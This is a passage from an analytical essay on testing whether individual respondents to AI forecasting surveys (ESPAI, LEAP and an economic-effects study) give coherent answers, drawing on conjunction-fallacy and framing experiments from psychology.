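| FAOL | 20 | 30 | 100 |

Five occupations and three probabilities give 15 comparisons. Four are ties, which the rule allows, such as the 30 years Marco gave for both surgeons and FAOL. Two break the rule, because he put the 50% date for FAOL ten years before the one for AI researchers and twenty years before the one for psychotherapists.

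The ten-year difference could be due to rounding. If Marco rounds to the nearest ten, he may have had about 35 years in mind for both AI researchers and FAOL, and rounded one up and the other down. Rounding can't explain the difference for psychotherapists, because 50 would stand for at least 45 and 30 for at most 35. He may have been thinking of an economy that runs almost entirely on machines but still has a few human psychotherapists. That is a sensible forecast, but it isn't FAOL as the survey defines it.

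In the fixed-years wording, a consistent person can't give FAOL a higher chance than they give any of the five occupations. Many people will pass this test without showing much consistency, because at least half of the FAOL answers for 10 years ahead were 0%, which can't be higher than any other answer. An analyst should therefore also report the results for people who gave FAOL more than 0%.

Data cleaning can also create violations. Some people wrote a calendar year, such as 2033, when the question called for a number of years. Grace and colleagues corrected this by subtracting 2023 from any answer between 2000 and 3000. If a very sceptical researcher really meant 1,000 years for psychotherapists and 2,500 years for FAOL, the correction would change the second answer to 477 years and make her answers look incoherent. There can't be many such people, but it is worth checking the answers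 of anyone who seems to expect FAOL centuries before their last occupation.

This test can only detect FAOL dates that are too early. Marco could put FAOL 300 years after psychotherapists without breaking the rule, because some other occupation might take longer. But such a long gap would be odd, since he chose psychotherapists as "among the final ones". Knowing how long the gap usually is could help explain the late FAOL forecasts. If most people put FAOL close to the date for their own last occupation, those forecasts probably depend heavily on the hardest job each person could think of.

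### HLMI and the four tasks

HLMI can't arrive before machines can do each task that human workers do. The survey counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year. That condition is easier to meet than already having the system, so if anything, the task should become feasible before HLMI arrives.

Before running this test, an analyst has to decide which of the 39 tasks it covers. Folding laundry, phone banking and transcribing speech are ordinary work, which HLMI requires machines to do better and more cheaply than people. Other tasks restrict how the machine may do them, such as outrunning the fastest humans over five kilometres in a two-legged robot body, or defeating the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played. HLMI allows machines to use wheels and any amount of training, so a person could coherently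 expect it before either of these tasks.

The hardest tasks are the best test of whether a person's answers are consistent, because few people are likely to put HLMI before a task they expect soon. In the combined forecasts from 2023, most tasks reach a 50% chance within ten years, while HLMI takes 24. The dates are closer to HLMI for wiring a house (17 years), carrying out and writing up a machine learning study (19 years), and proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal (22 years). Solving a famous open problem in mathematics comes after HLMI, at 27 years, but human workers may never set a standard for machines to beat on that task.

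Lena, the invented researcher in the HLMI group, got the fixed-years wording and four tasks. Suppose she answered as follows:

| Milestone | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Fold laundry | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Wire a new house | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Write a bestselling novel | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 90% | 100% | 100% |

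Lena's answers for 20 years can be coherent even though they seem to break the rule, with a 50% chance for HLMI and only 40% for house wiring. Only the HLMI question told her to assume that science continues without major disruption. If d is the chance she gives to a disruption in those 20 years, her answer for wiring has to be at least (1 − d) × 50%, so 40% is coherent if d is 20% or more. That is a gloomy view, though some researchers may hold it. If she had given wiring 10%, d would have to be at least 80%, and a misjudgement would be a much more likely explanation.

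The last column compares answers about different periods, so it can miss some inconsistencies. Lena's 80% for wiring within 50 years is higher than her 70% for HLMI within 40, as it should be, but she might have given wiring less than 70% if asked about 40 years too. An answer below 70% for wiring within 50 years would still have been clearly inconsistent, because the extra ten years can't make wiring less likely.

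The FAOL group was also asked about four tasks, which allows another test. In 2023, about 80 people probably forecast both the occupation of AI researcher and the task of carrying out a machine learning study and writing a paper about it. The occupation includes this task, so the occupation shouldn't become automatable before the task does.

### Extremely bad outcomes and extinction

Almost everyone divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and later answered one of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment. The averages don't fit together well. In 2023, the average probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 9%, but the average given to extinction or disempowerment was 16.2% for the question about AI advances in general, 19.4% for the one about loss of control and 14.4% for the one limited to the next 100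 years.

Both answers in this comparison come from the same people. Each of the three extinction groups is a random part of the sample that answered the question about overall impact, so each group should also have given extremely bad outcomes a probability of about 9%. The gap between one person's answers therefore averages between 5 and 10 percentage points, depending on the version of the extinction question.

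The published figures also imply that more than a handful of people account for the gap. In the group asked about a disaster through loss of control, 51.4% gave it a probability of at least 10%. In the whole sample, 37.8% gave at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes, and the share in this group should be about the same. If so, at least 13.6% of the group, or about 90 of 661 people, must have given at least 10% to a disaster through loss of control but less than 10% to extremely bad outcomes. Chance could change this estimate by about five percentage points either way. Matching each person's answers in the public data would give an exact count.

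Grace and colleagues note that the two types of question got similar answers and suggest that people who gave some probability to an "extremely bad" outcome were mostly thinking of extinction or disempowerment. The medians support this, at 5% for extremely bad outcomes and 5% or 10% for the extinction questions. The averages don't, because the average probability given to extinction or disempowerment is nearly twice the average for extremely bad outcomes, which should include both.

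The mismatch was smaller in 2022, when the average for extremely bad outcomes was 14%. That average fell by five points in 2023, while the averages for the two extinction questions asked in both years hardly changed. AI Impacts says it changed the order of some questions in 2023 and invited authors from more venues, but there is no way to tell from the averages whether either change caused the drop.

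People who gave extinction the higher number aren't necessarily incoherent, because only the question about overall impact assumes that HLMI will exist. Let h be the chance a person gives to HLMI ever existing, x the chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, and q the chance of an AI catastrophe if it doesn't. If she counts every catastrophe as an extremely bad outcome of HLMI whenever HLMI exists, her answer on extinction can be at most:

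h × x + (1 − h) × q

Suppose Lena puts h at 90%, x at 5%, and the probability of a catastrophe through loss of control at 10%. Her answers are coherent only if q is at least 55%, since 90% × 5% + 10% × 55% = 10%. Even a risk that high in a world without HLMI is reasonable if Lena thinks that little could stop HLMI from being built except a catastrophe caused by cruder AI. In that case, if HLMI never gets built, such a catastrophe is probably the reason.

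This can explain only a limited difference between the two answers. Even if q were 100%, Lena couldn't coherently give more than 14.5% to extinction. For a person with the same h who gave 2% to extremely bad outcomes, the limit would be 11.8%, so an answer of 50% for extinction would be far too high. The survey has no direct question about h, so an analyst would have to assume a value or estimate one from the person's HLMI forecast.

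The two questions also differ in scope. "Extremely bad" could include disasters that leave humanity alive and in charge, which should make that number larger. But some respondents may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, for example if they imagine machines that govern well and treat people kindly. AI Impacts acknowledges in its FAQ that it isn't clear which outcomes respondents have in mind, and says that some mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments.

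The question format may also contribute to the mismatch. Someone who has no idea whether AI will cause extinction might answer 50% when asked about it alone. The same person, with no idea which of five outcomes to expect, might give each one 20%. Both answers come from the same ignorance, but they are inconsistent as probabilities. This explanation is especially easy to check, because if it is right, there should be a cluster of people who answered exactly 50% on extinction.

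### How to run the tests on the public data

AI Impacts invites readers of *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* to download and analyze that round's data, which it describes as "slightly cleaned and anonymized". The cleaned answers from 2023 are also public, and Adamczewski includes his source data with his open code. His program fits a curve to each person's answers. A fitted curve can break a rule that the answers themselves follow, so a test of individual consistency should use the unfitted answers.

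The same procedure works for each rule:

1. Put all of one person's answers in the same row, and keep the people who answered both questions.
2. Analyse the two timing wordings separately. Compare probabilities for people who got fixed years, and numbers of years for people who got fixed probabilities.
3. Count equal answers as consistent.
4. Count the violations again after allowing for rounding, for example by ignoring differences of up to 5 percentage points or 10 years.
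5. Report the share of people with at least one violation as well as the share of all comparisons that break the rule.

The last step matters because each person had many chances to break the rule. If 2% of comparisons broke it at random, about 26% of people with 15 comparisons would have at least one violation. Reporting that a quarter of researchers contradicted themselves would then be correct but misleading about how carefully they answered.

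The analyst can also estimate how many violations to expect from unrelated answers by pairing each respondent's FAOL dates with another respondent's dates for the five occupations. If 25% of these artificial respondents broke the rule, compared with 5% of the real ones, most real respondents would have made their answers fit together, even if some failed. If the two figures were about the same, there would be little sign that anyone had tried. A low count alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because FAOL forecasts are so late that even dates from different people will often be in the right order.

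The 2023 round is the best place to start because it has the most respondents. If 10% of the 774 people in the FAOL group broke a rule, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. With the 202 people from 2022, it would be about 4 points, and with the 97 from 2016, about 6.

### Why these tests can't explain the largest gaps

A researcher could pass all of these tests and still contradict herself about HLMI and FAOL. Suppose Lena had put the 50% date for HLMI 20 years away and the dates for her four tasks earlier than that, but would have put psychotherapists 60 years away and FAOL 70 if she had been assigned to the other group. Her answers would follow the rules within either group of questions, but her dates for HLMI and FAOL would be 50 years apart. Conversely, a person who carelessly put FAOL before surgeons might have given the same date for HLMI and FAOL.

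The test on occupations does little to explain why FAOL dates are so much later than HLMI dates, because it can only detect FAOL dates that are too early. The test on tasks could help more. If many people gave HLMI a higher chance than house wiring, their HLMI dates would be too early by their own standards. Part of the 69-year gap would then come from HLMI dates that are too early rather than FAOL dates that are too late.

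None of the tests can explain the difference between the timing wordings, because each person saw only one wording. According to AI Impacts, the 50% date for HLMI in 2022 was 29 years away in one wording and 46 in the other. The gap was also 17 years in 2023. Someone who gives perfectly ordered dates might, if asked for probabilities instead, give equally well-ordered answers that imply a much later date.

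The answers about tasks could still improve the estimate of how many people must be inconsistent about HLMI and FAOL, because people in both groups gave them. Imagine sorting everyone into a fast half and a slow half, according to whether they expect their tasks earlier or later than other people who forecast the same ones. The table shows invented shares of each half who put the 50% date within 30 or 80 years:

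| | HLMI within 30 years | FAOL within 30 years | HLMI within 80 years | FAOL within 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast half | 90% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Slow half | 20% | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| Everyone | 55% | 25% | 90% | 60% |

Across everyone, the gap between HLMI and FAOL is 30 points at both 30 and 80 years, so at least 30% of people must put FAOL after HLMI. But the gap is 50 points for the fast half at 30 years and 50 points for the slow half at 80 years. At least half of each group must therefore put FAOL after HLMI, which raises the minimum for everyone to 50%. Sorting people this way can never lower the true minimum, though very small groups would make the estimate unreliable.

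The method works only if the HLMI and FAOL questions didn't affect the answers used for sorting. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts put HLMI and FAOL in the first of seven parts and the tasks in the fifth. If thinking about surgeons and psychotherapists made the FAOL group more cautious about tasks too, some people would be in the slow half only because of the questions they got, and the two groups within each half would no longer be comparable. Sorting people by something the survey couldn't change, such as where they studied as undergraduates, would be safer, but that is probably less closely related to how soon they expect machines to take over human work.

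## Same-person evidence from repeat surveys and forecasting panels

Some survey teams contact respondents again, either to ask about inconsistent forecasts or to repeat a question months or years later. The results can show how individuals make and change their forecasts, which a single round of ESPAI mostly can't.

### Coherence checks in a survey on AI's economic effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. The AI experts were 27 people in the AI industry and 25 policy researchers. The survey took eight hours on average.

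For an outcome such as economic growth in 2030, each person gave an overall forecast and three more that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. They also gave a probability for each scenario. All these answers came from the same person, so the team could check them against one another:

| What triggered a query | Is it a coherence rule? |
|---|---|
| The overall forecast is lower or higher than all three scenario forecasts | Yes |
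| The average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is very far from the overall forecast | Only roughly |
| Unemployment and three types of employment add up to more than 100% | Yes, if all four are shares of the same total |
| The forecasts don't steadily rise or steadily fall from slow to rapid progress | No. Moderate progress could create jobs and rapid progress destroy them |
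| Faster progress raises an outcome in 2030 but lowers it in 2050, or the reverse | No. The effects could change over time |
| Faster progress has the opposite effect to the one that more than 85% of participants expect | No. This is disagreement with other people |
| The forecast is outside set limits, such as growth below −2% or above 30% a year | No, but it may be a typing error |

The team also checked that the scenario probabilities added up to 100%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the rules aren't strict logical requirements. They wanted to confirm that people intended their unusual forecasts.

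The rule about the weighted average is so loose that it hardly tests anything. As the team states it, a forecaster breaks the rule only if the average differs from her overall forecast by more than five times that forecast. If she expects growth of 2.5%, her scenario forecasts would have to average more than 15% or less than −10%. A typical forecast for labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is 60%, so the average would have to be above 360%, which is impossible.

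However, a participant's overall forecast need not equal the weighted average of her conditional forecasts, because participants gave medians. In an example from the paper's appendix, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of about 8% if it happens and about 2% otherwise. The weighted average is 4.4%, but her overall median should be about 2.6%, since she thinks growth will probably be near 2%.

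An overall median must also fall within the range of the scenario medians. Suppose Nadia's median for growth is 3% with slow progress, 4% with moderate progress and 5% with rapid progress. Whichever scenario occurs, she thinks growth is at least as likely to be above 3% as below it, so she can't coherently give an overall median of 2.5%.

### Who failed the checks?

The team emailed economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers had triggered a query. The email described the rule, listed the answers in question and invited people to revise them, but said they could leave any forecast that reflected their true beliefs. People who reported spending a lot of time on this received another $50. The team did not contact the public.

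After the revisions, the team removed forecasts only for breaking the range rule. It doesn't report how many people broke each rule at first or how many revised their answers. But the sample sizes before and after filtering show how many people still broke the range rule for 2030, 2050 or both:

| Group | Participants | Removed from growth results | Removed from labor force results | Could revise? |
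|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 5 (7%) | 9 (13%) | Yes |
| AI experts | 52 | 5 (10%) | 5 (10%) | Yes |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 3 (8%) | 4 (11%) | Yes |
| Public | 401 | 140 (35%) | 175 (44%) | No |

The public's recorded failure rate is about four times the experts', but the experts' figures count only the failures that remained after the emails, while the public's include every failure. The experts may have made far fewer mistakes to begin with, or they may have corrected many of them.

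The public's failure rate is high even for a single year. For growth in 2030, 106 of the 401 people (26%) broke the range rule. If a person's four numbers were unrelated, the overall forecast would be the lowest or highest of the four about half the time, so the public did better than that, but not by a wide margin.

The failures were also concentrated in certain people. In the growth forecasts, 106 people broke the rule for 2030 and 115 broke it for 2050. Since 140 people broke it at least once, 81 must have broken it for both years. If failures for the two years were unrelated, only about 30 people would have done so.

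One possible reason is that some people misread the question in the same way for both years. They may have taken the overall forecast to mean growth without AI, then added something for AI in every scenario. Others may have expected even less progress than the slow scenario describes. Respondents were told to choose the scenario that best matched their views, so the slow scenario also covered slower progress, but a sceptic might have imagined exactly the world it described. Some failures may also be trivial, because the rule does not allow for rounding. For example, an overall forecast of 2.4% fails if the lowest scenario forecast is 2.5%.

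### Did the checks change the results?

The combined effect of revision and filtering on the median forecasts was small. The economists' overall growth forecast stayed at 2.5% for both years, and their 2030 forecast with rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. The forecasts for 2050 with rapid progress changed as follows:

| Group | Annual growth, before and after | Labor force participation, before and after |
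|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5%, 3.5% | 55.5%, 55% |
| AI experts | 5.4%, 5.3% | 55%, 54% |
| Superforecasters | 4.5%, 4% | 53.5%, 54.6% |
| Public | 5%, 4.5% | 57%, 57.7% |

Karger and colleagues note that these changes are small compared with the participants' own uncertainty. That is reassuring about the medians, but it is weak evidence about individuals. Excluding 44% of the public respondents from the labor force results moved the median by less than one percentage point, so a survey can produce much the same headline figure with or without many incoherent respondents.

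### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which employs several of the researchers who wrote the economic study, also runs a three-year panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the panel uses monthly surveys to track what experts and the public believe about AI. Most months have new questions, so a long series of surveys doesn't necessarily provide repeated answers to the same question.

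The panel first repeated a question in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times, about nine months apart. They gave probabilities for how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

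The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Individual forecasts changed much more than these averages did. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, but 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The institute doesn't make clear whether these percentages include the public, whose average barely changed.

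Some experts also changed which level they thought most likely. The share who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of the experts must have switched to it, and more may have if others switched away.

None of this shows that anyone was incoherent, since a person can change her forecast for 2040 after nine months of news about AI. Very different forecasts a few days apart would be stronger evidence of incoherence, but the institute doesn't report asking anyone again that soon.

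#### Different questions about the same scenarios

LEAP also shows how a change of question can look like a change of opinion. In its first wave, panelists considered three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. The institute initially presented these estimates as the probabilities of the scenarios.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argued that the question was so long and complex that many respondents had probably misread it. The LEAP team corrected its description of the results but said the problem didn't affect the main findings. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

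The economic study used similar scenarios but asked for the probability that each one would be the panel's most common choice. Suppose Nadia is certain that 45% of the panel will choose slow progress, 35% moderate and 20% rapid. For the rapid scenario, she should answer 20% to LEAP's question and 0% to the economic study's.

Economists in the later study gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, compared with 23% in LEAP. The two studies asked different questions of different groups, so the gap doesn't show a contradiction or a loss of confidence in AI. Participants in the economic study had also seen LEAP's preliminary averages, which might have influenced their answers.

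In late 2025, one of LEAP's authors wrote that the team was including wording tests in the panel and would publish more about them. The Forecasting Research Institute's account of the eighth wave contains no such experiment. If the team gives two wordings to separate random groups, the results will have the same limits as ESPAI's. But because the same people answer repeatedly, the team could give each person one wording in one month and the other in a later month.

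### What can a change in one person's forecast mean?

Suppose Ingrid gives a milestone a 30% chance in January and a 45% chance in October. She may have learned something in between, for example that a new AI model can do work she had expected to take another decade. The question may have changed, for example from whether a machine could do something to whether anyone could buy such a machine. Or her opinion may be so unsettled that she could have said anything from 30% to 45% on either day.

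Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using only her two answers. Asking exactly the same question both times rules out a change of wording as the cause. To measure how unsettled the answers are, researchers need to repeat the question after a short interval in which little has happened.

Suppose the team asks everyone again two weeks after the January survey. The average answer is the same, but individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 13% of people will move by at least 15 points in either direction, even without any important news. Ingrid's 15-point rise is therefore weak evidence that she has learned anything.

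Between January and October, individual changes have a standard deviation of 12.5 points. If the instability is the same as before and unrelated to real changes of opinion, the standard deviation of the real changes is:

√(12.5² − 10²) = 7.5 points

Most of the variation in this example comes from unstable answers, even though people had nine months to learn more. Without the two-week repeat, an analyst might attribute all the variation to new information.

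Group averages are easier to interpret because random changes in individual answers tend to cancel out. If 100 people's answers each changed randomly by 10 points, the average would typically move by only one point, so random changes would be a hard way to explain an average rise of five points.

The same reasoning suggests that the rise in LEAP was more than random instability. If 26% of people moved by more than one level and the changes follow a bell curve, the changes have a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. Even if only 100 of the 264 people were experts, random changes would typically move the experts' average by about 0.09 levels, less than half of the observed rise of 0.20.

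But a difference in a question's context can shift everyone's answers in the same direction, and that shift won't cancel out. The eighth wave also asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive and what might block it. If people considered those questions first, they may have thought differently about AI's importance in 2040.

### AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2019

The recontact study closest to ESPAI is now mainly of historical interest. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people they counted as respondents to the 2016 survey and received 84 replies. After exclusions, they could match forecasts across the two surveys for 49 people on HLMI and 41 people on narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel.

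The HLMI question kept its 2016 definition, and each of the 49 people was asked about timing in the same wording as before. Their combined forecast for when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The change wasn't statistically significant, so it could plausibly have come from the small sample rather than a general change of opinion.

The combined dates don't show how far individuals moved. Part of the shift could come from people repeating their old answers. Someone who said "30 years" in 2016 meant 2046, but the same answer in 2019 meant 2049. If everybody had done this, the combined date would have moved by about three years. The dates in the fixed-years wording also shifted, because "20 years from now" meant 2036 in the first survey and 2039 in the second. A person whose beliefs hadn't changed should therefore have given the same probability or a slightly higher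 one.

The milestones are harder to compare because their definition changed. In 2016 respondents estimated when a milestone would be feasible, but in 2019 they estimated when somebody would have achieved it and made it public. The 2019 definition is harder to meet, so a person could give a later date the second time without having changed her mind about the technology.

The stricter condition can't explain an earlier date, so Zhang and colleagues say they can be certain that beliefs have changed when a date moves earlier. That is too strong for an individual, whose date could also move earlier because their answers are unstable. The inference is more convincing when a large group's forecasts move much earlier. For the bestselling novel, the 50% date in the main 2019 sample was about 25 years earlier than in 2016, but the forecasts in the two years came from different researchers.

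The people who replied also weren't typical of everyone in the 2016 survey. Only 14% had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. The change in the matched forecasts may therefore not apply to those who didn't reply, but this difference doesn't explain the change, since the forecasts at both dates come from the same people.

#### Newly contacted researchers

In the study's separate sample of newly contacted researchers, the team excluded 12 of the 310 people who answered the forecasting questions, or about 4%, because their probabilities didn't rise over time. The corresponding figure in ESPAI 2023 was 7%, but people there usually answered more timing questions and so had more chances to make this kind of error.

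The two timing wordings again produced different forecasts in that sample. Zhang and colleagues describe the fixed-probabilities forecasts as 57% shorter than the others, but their model uses the logarithm of the number of years, so its coefficient of −0.57 corresponds to forecasts about 43% shorter. The wording effect is still large, but it comes from comparing different people. The recontacted researchers kept their original wording, so the study can't show whether any of them would have contradicted themselves if asked both ways.

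### What each design reveals, and what corrections hide

Checking answers, inviting revisions and repeating questions provide different information about individuals:

| Design | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The form rejects impossible answers as people enter them | Whether people can produce a consistent set when they have to | The original mistakes disappear unless the software saves them |
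| The team queries answers afterwards and invites revisions | Which mistakes people withdraw when someone points them out | Readers need both the original and the revised answers |
| The team repeats the question months or years later | How far a person's forecast has moved | New information and unstable answers look the same |
| The team repeats the question after a week or two | How much answers vary when little has happened | People may remember and repeat their first answer |

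Suppose 30 of the 100 people in one survey break a rule. After the team emails them, 20 correct their answers, and the team removes the other 10. In another survey of 100 people, 10 break the rule, none revise their answers, and the team removes all 10. Both surveys end with 90 coherent respondents, although the original failure rate was three times as high in the first.

Revisions can also remove genuine disagreement. An economist who learned that her forecast went in the opposite direction from those of more than 85% of participants might have changed it to fit in, even though her forecast was coherent. The email said she didn't have to revise it, but a query from the organizers can make an unusual opinion look like a mistake.

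Publishing the original answers alongside the revised ones would solve much of this problem. Recording why people changed or kept an answer would be even more useful, because it would help separate typing errors from inconsistent beliefs about AI. A respondent who understands the rule and still defends both forecasts may hold inconsistent beliefs, or may have read the question in a way the team overlooked.

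## How answers change when one person sees both questions

A survey could ask Lena for both her HLMI and FAOL forecasts to see whether they conflict, but the first question may change her answer to the second. Suppose the school in the sports day example asks Ruth for the chance of rain in the afternoon, and she says 50%. It then asks for the chance of rain at any point that day. She would have said 30% if asked only this question, but she notices that the day includes the afternoon and says 55%. Her answers are coherent, but the school can't tell whether she already thought rain was that likely or only worked it out because of the questions.

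In psychology experiments, some people become consistent when they see both questions, while others remain as inconsistent as before. This depends largely on how easy it is to see the connection between the questions.

### Linda the bank teller

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) tested whether people's judgments follow the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than B alone. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. Participants then judged how likely it was that Linda is a bank teller, and how likely that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. The second can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

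The psychologists tested the rule in three ways. In an indirect test, one group judges "feminist bank teller" and another judges "bank teller", so nobody can compare the two. In a direct-subtle test, each person judges both as items in a longer list. In a direct-transparent test, each person judges both in a format that makes the connection hard to miss.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Separate groups of undergraduates ranked one statement or the other among five unrelated ones (1 is most probable) | Average rank of 3.3 for "feminist bank teller" and 4.4 for "bank teller" |
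| Direct-subtle | Undergraduates ranked both in a list of eight | 89% broke the rule |
| Direct-transparent | Undergraduates chose the more probable of the two | 85% broke the rule |
| Direct-transparent | Undergraduates rated each from 1 to 9 | 82% broke the rule |
| Direct-transparent | The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% broke the rule |
| Direct-transparent | Undergraduates chose which statement to bet on for $10 | 56% broke the rule |
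| Direct-transparent | Graduate students with several statistics courses rated each from 1 to 9 | 36% broke the rule |

Across all the direct-subtle tests, which included a similar problem about a man called Bill, 88% of people broke the rule. No such percentage can be calculated for the indirect test, because nobody in it judged both statements. Tversky and Kahneman call a violation in a direct comparison a conjunction fallacy, and one inferred from separate groups a conjunction error. The comparison between HLMI and FAOL is an indirect test, so in their terms it could show a conjunction error but not a conjunction fallacy.

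The undergraduates' average ranks were exactly the same in the direct-subtle test, so having both statements in the list didn't help them. We can therefore check how far the minimum share can fall below the actual share. Ranks among five other statements run from 1 to 6, so one person's two ranks can differ by at most 5. An average difference of 1.1 between the separate groups means that at least 22% of people would break the rule, before allowing for chance. When the same kind of students judged both statements, 89% broke it. A low minimum can thus go with a very high actual share, although the ratio doesn't carry over to HLMI and FAOL because the psychologists wrote the problem to produce errors.

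Doctors did no better than students. In a version about patients' symptoms, 103 internists ranked the probability of an unlikely symptom alone and of the same symptom combined with a likely one. In the direct tests, an average of 91% ranked the combination as more probable. To rule out a misreading, the researchers asked 62 of the doctors whether they had taken a single symptom to mean that the patient had no others, and 60 said no. When the researchers showed another 24 doctors their own mistakes, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

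That last step matters because Tversky and Kahneman count a judgment as a fallacy only if most people who make it would accept, once it was explained to them, that they had made a real error of reasoning and should have known better. Someone who says "I thought you meant something else" has misunderstood the question instead. The same would be true of a researcher who predicts HLMI in 20 years and FAOL in 70, then explains that she took "task" to mean something narrow.

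### Small changes that remove the error

Linda's description makes the wrong answer unusually tempting. In another problem, students estimated the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were both over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, yet 65% of the students gave it the higher percentage.

Also asking respondents to estimate the percentage of men over 55 reduced the error rate to 31%. Asking how many of 100 men fitted each description, instead of what percentage, reduced it to 25%. Making both changes reduced it to 11%.

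All four versions gave both questions to the same person and used the same rule, so seeing two questions together does not produce a single rate of inconsistency. A survey would probably get far fewer conflicting dates if it put HLMI and FAOL on the same page and included a question about how many occupations consist entirely of tasks than if it put them twenty questions apart.

### Professional forecasters and the invasion of Poland

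The experiment closest to an expert survey on AI took place in July 1982, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

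The second event can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but its average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the suspension. These are geometric means, which are less affected by very high answers than ordinary averages are. A question about oil showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The average was 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption, and 0.36% for the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices.

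This was an indirect test, so it has the same limits as the comparison between loss of control and AI advances in general. It does imply a minimum. The forecasters chose from nine categories, from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more". If those two count as 0.01% and 50%, one person's answers can differ by a factor of at most 5,000. The averages differ by a factor of about 3.4, so the minimum share is:

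log 3.4 ÷ log 5,000 ≈ 14%

With only 115 forecasters, chance could change that figure a good deal.

A forecaster might give a low estimate for the suspension because she cannot think of how it would happen. If she then saw the question that mentions Poland, she might see a way and raise her estimate. It would be misleading to say that she had believed the new number all along, because the second question gave her an idea she lacked. The new estimate might still be the better forecast, though a vivid story can also make an event seem more likely than it is.

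### When each group uses its own yardstick

Separate groups can also seem to contradict each other when no individual would. In 1999, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked people to rate how large a number was, from 1 for "very very small" to 10 for "very very large". One group rated the number 9, another rated 221, and 9 got the higher average rating. Birnbaum's explanation was that people compare each number with different numbers, so 9 seems large for a single-digit number and 221 seems small for a three-digit one.

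His example turns out to have another cause. In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) repeated it with 444 people and got the same result on the original scale, with average ratings of 6.1 for the number 9 and 4.5 for 221. But 60 of the 110 people who rated 9 on that scale gave it a 9, apparently because they were comparing it with the numbers on the scale, which ran from 1 to 10. When other participants used a slider without numbers, 221 got the higher rating.

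The general warning still holds, because the same team found examples that don't depend on the scale. On the slider, people rated 9 as larger than 009 and −2 as larger than 2, though presumably everyone in the experiment knew that 2 is larger than −2. The zeros in 009 suggest a comparison with three-digit numbers, and a minus sign brings other negative numbers to mind.

Birnbaum's problem is most serious for ratings, because what a person calls "large" depends on what they compare the number with. A probability of 30% has a fixed meaning, at least for people who use percentages with some care, and a year is the same length whether someone is asked about HLMI or FAOL. The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL therefore can't come from the two groups using different units.

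Context can still affect dates and probabilities by changing what people think about. Marco answered the question about FAOL just after considering surgeons and AI researchers, which may have changed his forecast itself, whereas the zeros in 009 changed only what counted as large. People may also treat very small probabilities partly as ratings. Someone who means "hardly any chance" may pick whichever available number looks small, which would help explain why "1 in X" answers were so much lower than percentages in Karger's experiment.

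### Do people repair their second answer?

Many psychologists avoid giving both versions of a question to one person because they expect participants to spot the connection. *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within‐Subject Designs* (Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, 2018) describes a long-standing assumption that people who discover the purpose of such an experiment will override their first answer and choose coherently.

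Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, tested this by giving 89 students both versions of three classic problems in random order. One problem offered a choice between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In the first version, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The second version describes the same choice in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people die for certain, and under the other there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do.

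In both analyses, most students preferred the certain option when the question mentioned lives saved and the gamble when it mentioned deaths. Lambdin and Shaffer conclude that it made no difference whether they analyzed only first answers or all of them. But subtracting the first answers from the totals in their article gives the second answers, and these look very different:

| Version | Chose the certain option when this version came first | Chose the certain option when it came second |
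|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 34 of 45 (76%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
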